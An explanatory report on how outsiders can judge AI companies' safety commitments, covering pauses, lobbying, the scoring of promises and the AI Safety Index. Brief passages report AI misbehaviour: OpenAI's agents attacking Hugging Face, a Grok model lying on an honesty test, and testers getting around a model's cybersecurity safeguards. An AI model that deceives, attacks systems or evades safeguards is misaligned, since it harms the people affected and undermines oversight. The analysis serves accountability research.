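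Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to Dario Amodei, no specific incident prompted the delay and he wanted a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic planned to use the extra time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files anyone would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

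The financial cost of the delay is uncertain. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks, but Anthropic would not lose all of that because its existing models remain on sale. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $800 million in sales. Anthropic will lose less if it makes up the time later in training.

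Several other motives fit the same facts. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Amodei was also campaigning for the whole industry to slow down, and his case is more persuasive if Anthropic goes first. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, so it could not lower the price at which the company sold those shares. Still, the delay is better evidence than a call for others to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, but, as the Future of Life Institute points out, both made it conditional on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time, so neither would have to stop unless all of them did.

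### A withheld model and a lost contract

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance, but did not release it to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 a run. The decision can be read as a safety measure, in which Anthropic gave up sales to keep a dangerous tool from criminals while software makers repaired their products.

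A less careful company might also have held Mythos back. Its lawyers would have worried about liability for the first large attack, and serving a big model to millions of users takes many chips. News that a product is too powerful to sell is also very effective advertising. Government pressure was another possible reason. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. We can learn about Anthropic's priorities only from what it did before that order, because afterwards it had no choice.

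Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows more clearly what a competitor would have done. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. It stood to lose more because the Pentagon had threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, which could drive away other military contractors. The Pentagon carried out the threat, though Voss reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. Soon after Anthropic refused, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

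Anthropic's losses from refusing were therefore large and foreseeable, and a close competitor had found terms it could accept. That makes the refusal one of the stronger pieces of evidence in this area. Anthropic also benefited, because Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps and staff who opposed military work had less reason to leave. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, offers a less flattering interpretation, in which Anthropic feels entitled to pursue its business aggressively, and even to challenge the government, because it believes in its own commitment to safety. On this view the belief is sincere, but it may also make the company slow to notice when its principles and its interests coincide.

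The refusal is also evidence about only one kind of caution. A company may sacrifice a lot to defend the limits in its contract and still know little about how its system is used within them. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Amodei was later asked about Claude's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that a human had made the final decision and that Anthropic's limits had not been crossed.

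Outsiders could test some of the rival explanations if they had the right records.

| Decision | Rival explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Fear of lawsuits and further break-ins | Reasons given in internal messages at the time; any pause without an incident |
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos | Too few chips to serve the public | Spare capacity at the time; paying customers turned away |
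| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Publicity and keeping staff | Limits kept or dropped in contracts that the press never covered |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Chips or data not ready in November | The training schedule before the decision; the eventual release date |

### Lobbying and campaign money

Political spending has an advantage over pauses as evidence because it can be compared with a company's public statements. In 2023, while Sam Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law, as TIME reported that June. A company might sincerely favour regulation and still object to a badly written rule, so the useful evidence is which provisions it opposed. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk, a position that would have reduced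 its obligations.

Lobbying totals are less useful because American disclosures list how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took. Campaign money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than a payment by the company would be.

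In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The sum was small for Anthropic, about 0.07% of the $30 billion it raised from investors that month. The side it chose is more informative than the amount, especially since others in the industry were paying to defeat laws requiring such safeguards.

AI safety laws can also be good for business. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American companies are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, erode their commercial edge. A rule that restricted such models would help Anthropic and OpenAI whether or not it improved safety. Fixed compliance costs also favour large companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.03% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue but a tenth of the revenue of a company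 earning $50 million. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The most revealing comparison is between a company's public positions and its private drafts. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic notes its support for state transparency laws and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. But a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing. He judged it stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and weaker in others. Anthropic may have believed that one national standard would be safer than many state ones. To judge that, readers would need to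 check whether the draft replaced each state duty it removed with an equally strong federal one.

### Whether a careful company could spend little

All of these indicators face the objection that a company may spend little on safety because its models are too weak to do much harm or its methods are unusually efficient. A company may also devote a large share of its compute to safety because it builds the most dangerous models or is cleaning up after an accident.

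Independent tests of dangerous capabilities would show whether a company's models are weaker than the leading companies' models. If they are a year behind, it is fair to compare the company's safety spending with what the leading companies spent a year ago, when their models were equally capable. The company's safety spending should also rise as its models improve. If its models have caught up but the share it spends on safety is the same as two years earlier, weaker models no longer explain the low figure.

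If a company spends less on safety because it is more efficient, its test results should reflect that. Suppose outside testers attack two equally capable models 1,000 times each. They succeed 4 times against the model from a company that spends 3% of its compute on safety, and 12 times against the model from a company that spends 9%. The first company's low spending would then not be a sign of neglect. But the test covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and when success rates are this low, it takes many attempts to distinguish a real difference from chance.

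Waiting times would help show whether safety teams use a small share of the company's chips because they work efficiently or because managers neglect them. If safety researchers wait ten days for chips and capability researchers wait two, the safety teams have work they cannot do, and managers are giving them less than they need. AI companies already log who requests chips and when, so an auditor could compare the waiting times without deciding how much safety spending is enough.

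## Company promises compared with later conduct

Outsiders can't say that a company spends too little on safety until they decide how much would be enough. They can avoid this problem by judging the company against its own promises. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to test their models, protect them from theft and stop development if the danger becomes too great. But people who compare these promises with later conduct often disagree about what a company promised, and sometimes nobody outside the company can tell what it did.

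### How to score a promise

Scorers should start with the exact text of a promise and its date, because companies revise their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Scorers should compare a company's conduct with the version in force at the time.

Scorers then write down what triggers the promise and what evidence would show that the company complied. They should do this before looking at the company's conduct, since people who already know the result tend to let it influence how they read an ambiguous sentence. Finally, they choose one of six outcomes. The table applies these to an invented promise, "We will test each new flagship model for dangerous capabilities before we release it."

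| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company finished the tests before the release and published the results |
| Late | It ran the tests three weeks after the release |
| Partly kept | It tested for hacking but not for help with biological weapons, which its policy also lists |
| Rewritten before it applied | A month before the release, it changed "each new flagship model" to "models where we consider it appropriate" |
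| Broken | It released the model and never tested it |
| Cannot be checked | It says that it ran the tests but shows nobody the results |

A promise gets no score until the situation it covers arises. If a company promises to stop training dangerous models and none of its models is dangerous, it has neither kept nor broken the promise. A promise with several parts needs a score for each part. The record should also include the company's defence, because a score of "broken" may depend on a reading that the company disputes.

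### How the denominator changes a compliance rate

Suppose a company has made 40 promises. It kept 12, was late with 3, partly kept 5, rewrote 6 before they applied and broke 4. Outsiders cannot check the other 10.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, out of all promises | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |
| Kept, out of those that outsiders can check | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Kept or late, out of those that outsiders can check and the company did not rewrite | 15 ÷ 24 | 63% |
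| Kept, out of those either kept or broken | 12 ÷ 16 | 75% |

A critic could truthfully report a compliance rate of 30% and the company 75%. Leaving out rewritten promises is especially risky, because a company could then score 100% by rewriting every promise it was about to break. Leaving out promises that nobody can check similarly rewards secrecy. Publishing all six counts is safer, but they still don't show how important each promise is. A company that keeps nine promises to publish reports but breaks a promise to stop a dangerous launch has a compliance rate of 90%.

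### The White House commitments

The most thorough scoring so far covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored every company on each one. The researchers accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

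Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. If the two scorers had each said "yes" at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about 50%, so their actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

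The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
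| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find faults (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% (17% in the paper's summary) |

The two figures for weight security differ because of Palantir, which is credited with all three security indicators in the detailed results but listed in the summary among 11 companies with none. Without Palantir's three points, the average falls from 23% to 17%. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight either way.

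The overall average is 53% if every indicator counts equally, but 49% if every commitment does. The 92% for marking AI-generated content is inflated because eight of the companies made no audio or image models but still received full marks. Removing their 32 points and the 32 indicators that did not apply to them lowers the 53% average to 50% (224 out of 448).

### What a zero means

A zero means that the search found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. OpenAI, for example, got a zero for its insider threat programme. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentioned "Insider-Risk programs" as part of the company's security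 work. These may have started after 2024, or OpenAI may already have had them when it got the zero.

How much a zero counts against a company should depend on how often companies publish proof that they kept the promise. Suppose that 70 out of 100 companies keep a promise and 60% of those publish proof. Then 58 companies get a zero, and 28 of them (48%) kept the promise. If only 20% of the companies that keep the promise publish proof, as might happen with security, 86 companies get a zero and 56 of them (65%) kept it. A zero for security is therefore weaker evidence of a breach than a zero for something that companies like to advertise.

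A "yes" can also be misleading. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so without a commitment because it is useful advertising. Where a commitment's wording was vague, Wang and colleagues awarded the point for any constructive step. Twelve companies got credit for advancing AI safety research, and Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

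The researchers recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role in the industry and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, though the page is only the company's own account.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The group overlapped with the White House signatories and included xAI, Mistral and several companies from Asia and the Middle East. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each framework to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below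 those thresholds.

This promise is easier to score than most because it has a deadline and requires a published document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. By December 2025, ten of the original 16 companies and two of the four that joined later had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some companies joined very close to the deadline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that it added companies to the list on 7 February 2025.

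| What the rate measures | Companies | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled every part publicly, according to the Midas Project in February 2025 | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| Published a framework by December 2025 | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| The same, with the four companies that joined later | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Published conditions for halting both development and deployment by December 2025 | 6 of 16 | 38% |
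| Published a framework by December 2025 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI only) | 5 of 5 | 100% |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These companies had promised to publish a framework whether or not they caught up with the leading developers, although they could point out that the commitments concern models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which few of them build. The commitments also let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, which could excuse revising a threshold but hardly failing to publish a framework.

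Lateness is harder to judge when a promise has no deadline. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given access by late April 2024. In 2026, OpenAI gave British and American government testers early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the British team found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards in about ten hours. Each release should therefore count as a separate test of the promise, so that giving access one year does not make up for failing to give it in another.

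### When a promise gets in the way of a release

xAI has come closest to a clear breach. It missed the Seoul deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, then published a fuller framework in August 2025. This set a numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking, recounts that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%.

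xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control, the danger behind the limit, is arguably more likely with models that act on their own, as coding models do. xAI could also cite the framework's opening page, which describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". On that wording it had promised very little. On the wording of the limit itself, it broke the promise within a week.

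A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 49% would not show that the true rate was below half. Companies that use numerical limits should say how far below the limit a model must score.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards required by the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The dispute depends on one sentence in the framework, in a table of potential responses to less understood capabilities. For long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, the table's response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment (the model itself causing harm) "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Cybersecurity is a tracked category,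 and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in it.

OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests or in the judgement of internal experts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

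The table's layout gives some support to OpenAI's interpretation, since the response appears beside autonomy and not beside cybersecurity. But OpenAI published that interpretation in the same document that announced the model, which is too late to guide a scorer. It also conceded that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so even on its own interpretation, nobody could establish whether the requirement applied. A scorer could therefore defend "broken" or "cannot be checked", but not "kept".

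In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore still applied. When asked again, Google added that its own further tests had found the update safe to release.

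Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used that model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google may still have kept its promise, which was to evaluate the model, and Google says it did. Without dated test results, the score is "cannot be checked". "Material increase" is also vague, though most readers would agree that a jump from 31% to 85% qualifies.

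### Promises that companies changed

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give the team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years. Outsiders could not tell how much compute the team should receive each year, because they did not know how much OpenAI had secured and the promise included no yearly schedule. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 units, the team's share would have been 20,000. An even schedule would have delivered about 4,200 units by May 2024, when both leaders left, while a schedule weighted towards the later years might have delivered almost none.

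Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team, it never came close to receiving its share and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. When Leike left, he said the team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its research. That August, Sam Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company".

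Altman's version of the promise covered everything that OpenAI calls safety instead of one team. A broad definition of safety can make a company's safety share several times larger, as the made-up compute budget in the previous section showed. The original promise already applied when Altman restated it, so if Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI broke it. Checking the new promise would require figures that OpenAI has not published.

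Anthropic changed a promise that many people considered the strongest in the industry. In September 2023, it adopted the first responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes this type of policy as stating what level of capability a company can handle safely and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR already expected voluntary commitments of this kind to be insufficient. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its policy without the core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards.

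GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out Anthropic's defence. The risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers, so if Anthropic alone slowed down, less responsible companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because that could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

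Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, described this second problem. He wrote that the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is valuable because he had little to gain by admitting to the pressure, although the admission also helps to justify the change.

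Critics called the change a broken promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Another argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Some said they had made career decisions based on the old policy, or knew of people who had.

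Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically. His earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses in case competitors refused to follow. He also asked for specifics about who had promised what. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post that started the discussion, he explains that he had hoped such policies would influence regulation, and that the commitments did not have to be "ironclad" to do that.

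The text supports Karnofsky, because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had done so several times. But a promise to pause is of little use if the company can withdraw it when a pause becomes likely, and employees who presented it as binding gave a different impression. The score is "rewritten before it applied", if no model had already met the conditions for a pause. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own tests to know that, and those tests are where Karnofsky felt the pressure.

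OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A company that used such a clause would be keeping its promise as written, and readers could take the clause into account from the start. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

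### Promises kept, some of them at a cost

Watchdogs and reporters look for breaches, so kept promises are easy to miss. One comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said that his office had secured concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized". The agreement also required the non-profit that controls OpenAI to add, within a year, a director who did not sit on the company's board.

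OpenAI's non-profit met the second requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, acknowledges this but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. Nobody can check the promise to prioritise safety in the same way, because the agreement does not say how often safety must take priority, or over what.

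Anthropic kept a more demanding promise about deployment in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule it out. Eight days before the release, however, it had revised the policy's security requirements, narrowing the group of insiders from whom it had to protect the model's weights.

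OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level. These inconvenienced legitimate customers. On a deliberately difficult test, only 24% of the model's answers flagged by the monitor belonged to the restricted categories. Outsiders can confirm that the safeguards existed, but not that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires. Paid testers found six ways to bypass one of the main safeguards completely, and OpenAI decided they were no reason to delay the launch.

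Both companies declared that their models had reached a threshold when they could have claimed that the evidence was inconclusive. Companies therefore do not always give in to the pressure that Karnofsky described. Whether they do may depend on what the declaration requires, since a company can keep selling a model if it adds safeguards but not if it has to pause.

In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began the update in August 2026, as its Astra model neared the Critical level for hacking, and that new monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. In September it released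 Astra with a Critical rating. The expense suggests that the framework had some influence on what OpenAI did. But to conclude that OpenAI kept its promise, outsiders would need to know when it finished specifying the safeguards and what development continued before then.

### Pledges in other industries

Researchers who follow up corporate pledges in other industries have many more cases to study. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They found that 88 companies (8%) missed their targets and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them, which leaves 633 that met them. Those 633 are 61% of all the companies, but 88% of those that reported a result.

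A target may vanish because the company failed to meet it, merged or replaced it with a new one, but anyone who ignores vanished targets will still overestimate how reliable such pledges are. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no significant reaction from investors. The original announcements had brought better press coverage and higher environmental ratings. If AI companies face the same incentives, careless ones also have good reason to make promises.

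The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, made a much vaguer pledge. In August 2019, 181 of its members signed a statement committing their companies to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved signing it. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said they had not. Boards normally approve major policy changes, so the scholars concluded that the executives did not expect the statement to change much.

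In a 2022 follow-up study, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined the governance documents of companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement pledging to serve all stakeholders. Companies that revised their guidelines after signing generally did not raise the status of employees or other groups, and most kept a commitment to put shareholders first. Defenders of the statement say that it described how good companies already behaved. If so, it promised no change, and the signatories could not break it. An AI company's statement that "safety is our highest priority" has the same weakness.

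### What kept promises have in common

These cases suggest that companies are more likely to keep a promise that is specific, checkable, cheap and legally binding. The promise to appoint a new director at OpenAI's non-profit had all four features. The pledge of 20% of OpenAI's compute and Anthropic's promise to pause were expensive and voluntary, and neither survived in its original form.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. By mid-September, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, even though publishing one seems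 easy and the law made the framework binding.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the new document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. A high tier for loss of control would have been embarrassing soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so publishing one may have been harder than it looks.

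| Promise | Specific and checkable | Cheap | Binding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's extra non-profit director | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Risk tiers for OpenAI's 2026 models | Mostly | Apparently | Yes | None published by mid-September 2026 |
| Frameworks promised in Seoul | Yes | Yes | No | Published by 10 of 16, some of them late |
| Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 | Partly | No | No | Kept for deployment, partly rewritten for security |
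| xAI's honesty limit | Yes | No | No | Broken, on its plain wording |
| 20% of OpenAI's compute | Partly | No | No | Broken, if Kahn's sources are right |
| Anthropic's pause | Partly | No | No | Rewritten |

Seven cases cannot show which feature matters. If there were four promises that were easy to keep and four that were hard, and companies kept only the four easy ones, the probability of that split by luck would be 1 in 70. If they instead kept three easy ones and one hard one, the probability of a split at least that favourable to easy promises would be 24%. The features also tend to occur together, because a company can more readily be specific about a promise that is easy to keep. The promises are not a random sample either, as they are well known mostly because someone complained.

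Wang and colleagues' 480 scores offer a partial check on whether companies are less likely to keep more demanding promises. Companies nearly always published evidence for things that help sales or need little effort, such as describing a model's capabilities or joining a forum. Only two gave evidence of sharing non-public information about risks with the government, and only two gave evidence of providing their trust and safety teams with real resources or authority. But these scores measure what companies disclosed, and the most demanding promises may also be the hardest to document.

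If keeping a promise is better evidence when it requires more sacrifice, the promises that companies keep most often are the least useful as evidence. Suppose that 95% of safety-first companies and 85% of others keep a promise that requires little sacrifice, while 60% and 20% keep one that requires a lot. Keeping the first promise has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and keeping the second has a ratio of 3. Promises of the first kind make up most of a company's overall compliance rate, so that rate could be high without showing much about the company's priorities.

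### When the law requires a promise

SB 53 requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that breaks its own rules can therefore also break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small for these companies. Anthropic's revenue, for example, was about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An official finding that a company had misled the public could hurt it more than the fine.

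SB 53 largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain, which gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The detailed promises remained in the voluntary document. An auditor who checked only the legal one would probably find that Anthropic complied, but would learn little about how careful the company was. The Future of Life Institute similarly complains that the industry's frameworks "have weak teeth".

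A lawyer at a careful company might also advise keeping the binding text short, because the company could be fined for an honest mistake in a long one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, considers the law's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Scorers can allow for both points by keeping separate records of legal and voluntary promises and comparing each new version with the last. A promise that moves from the binding document to the voluntary one becomes weaker even if its wording stays the same.

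Companies' positions on the law can change too. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request included independent audits and shutdown controls. OpenAI could adopt both without waiting for the legislature, so its conduct in the meantime is a better test of its sincerity than the request.

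The greatest change may be that the state can demand evidence. The California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 over incidents involving its models, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A court may reject these allegations, but the case could bring out dated test results and internal messages, which would let outsiders score some promises they cannot check today.

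## Scorecards compiled from outside

Few investors, legislators or job applicants have time to check dozens of promises at nine companies. Scorecard compilers do this for them, add other public evidence and reduce everything to a grade. A grade is easy to quote and compare, but it depends on what evidence the compilers could find and how they weighted it.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

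The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. It came from company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged these grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. The table shows the overall results and four of the domains. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

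| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F | D | No |
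| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

The scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and one passage in the institute's report still gives it a C+. The institute appears to round down. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, and only Mistral would fail.

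Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute then weights all six domains equally, so a company's plan for controlling superhuman AI counts no more than its information sharing. The domain weights hardly affect the order of the top four, because none of them has a better letter grade in any domain than a company ranked above it. The lower ranks depend more on the weights. Going by the letter grades, xAI would rise from seventh to fifth if the institute left out current harms.

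Readers cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. A change of reviewers can also look like a change in a company. Suppose five reviewers give an average of 2.0, and one who gave 1.0 is replaced by one who gives 3.0. The average rises to 2.4, more than a full grade step, though the company has not changed. The institute added only one new reviewer for this edition, but without the individual grades nobody can check what difference that made. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments, at least reported how often their scorers agreed.

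### What the index can see of safety culture

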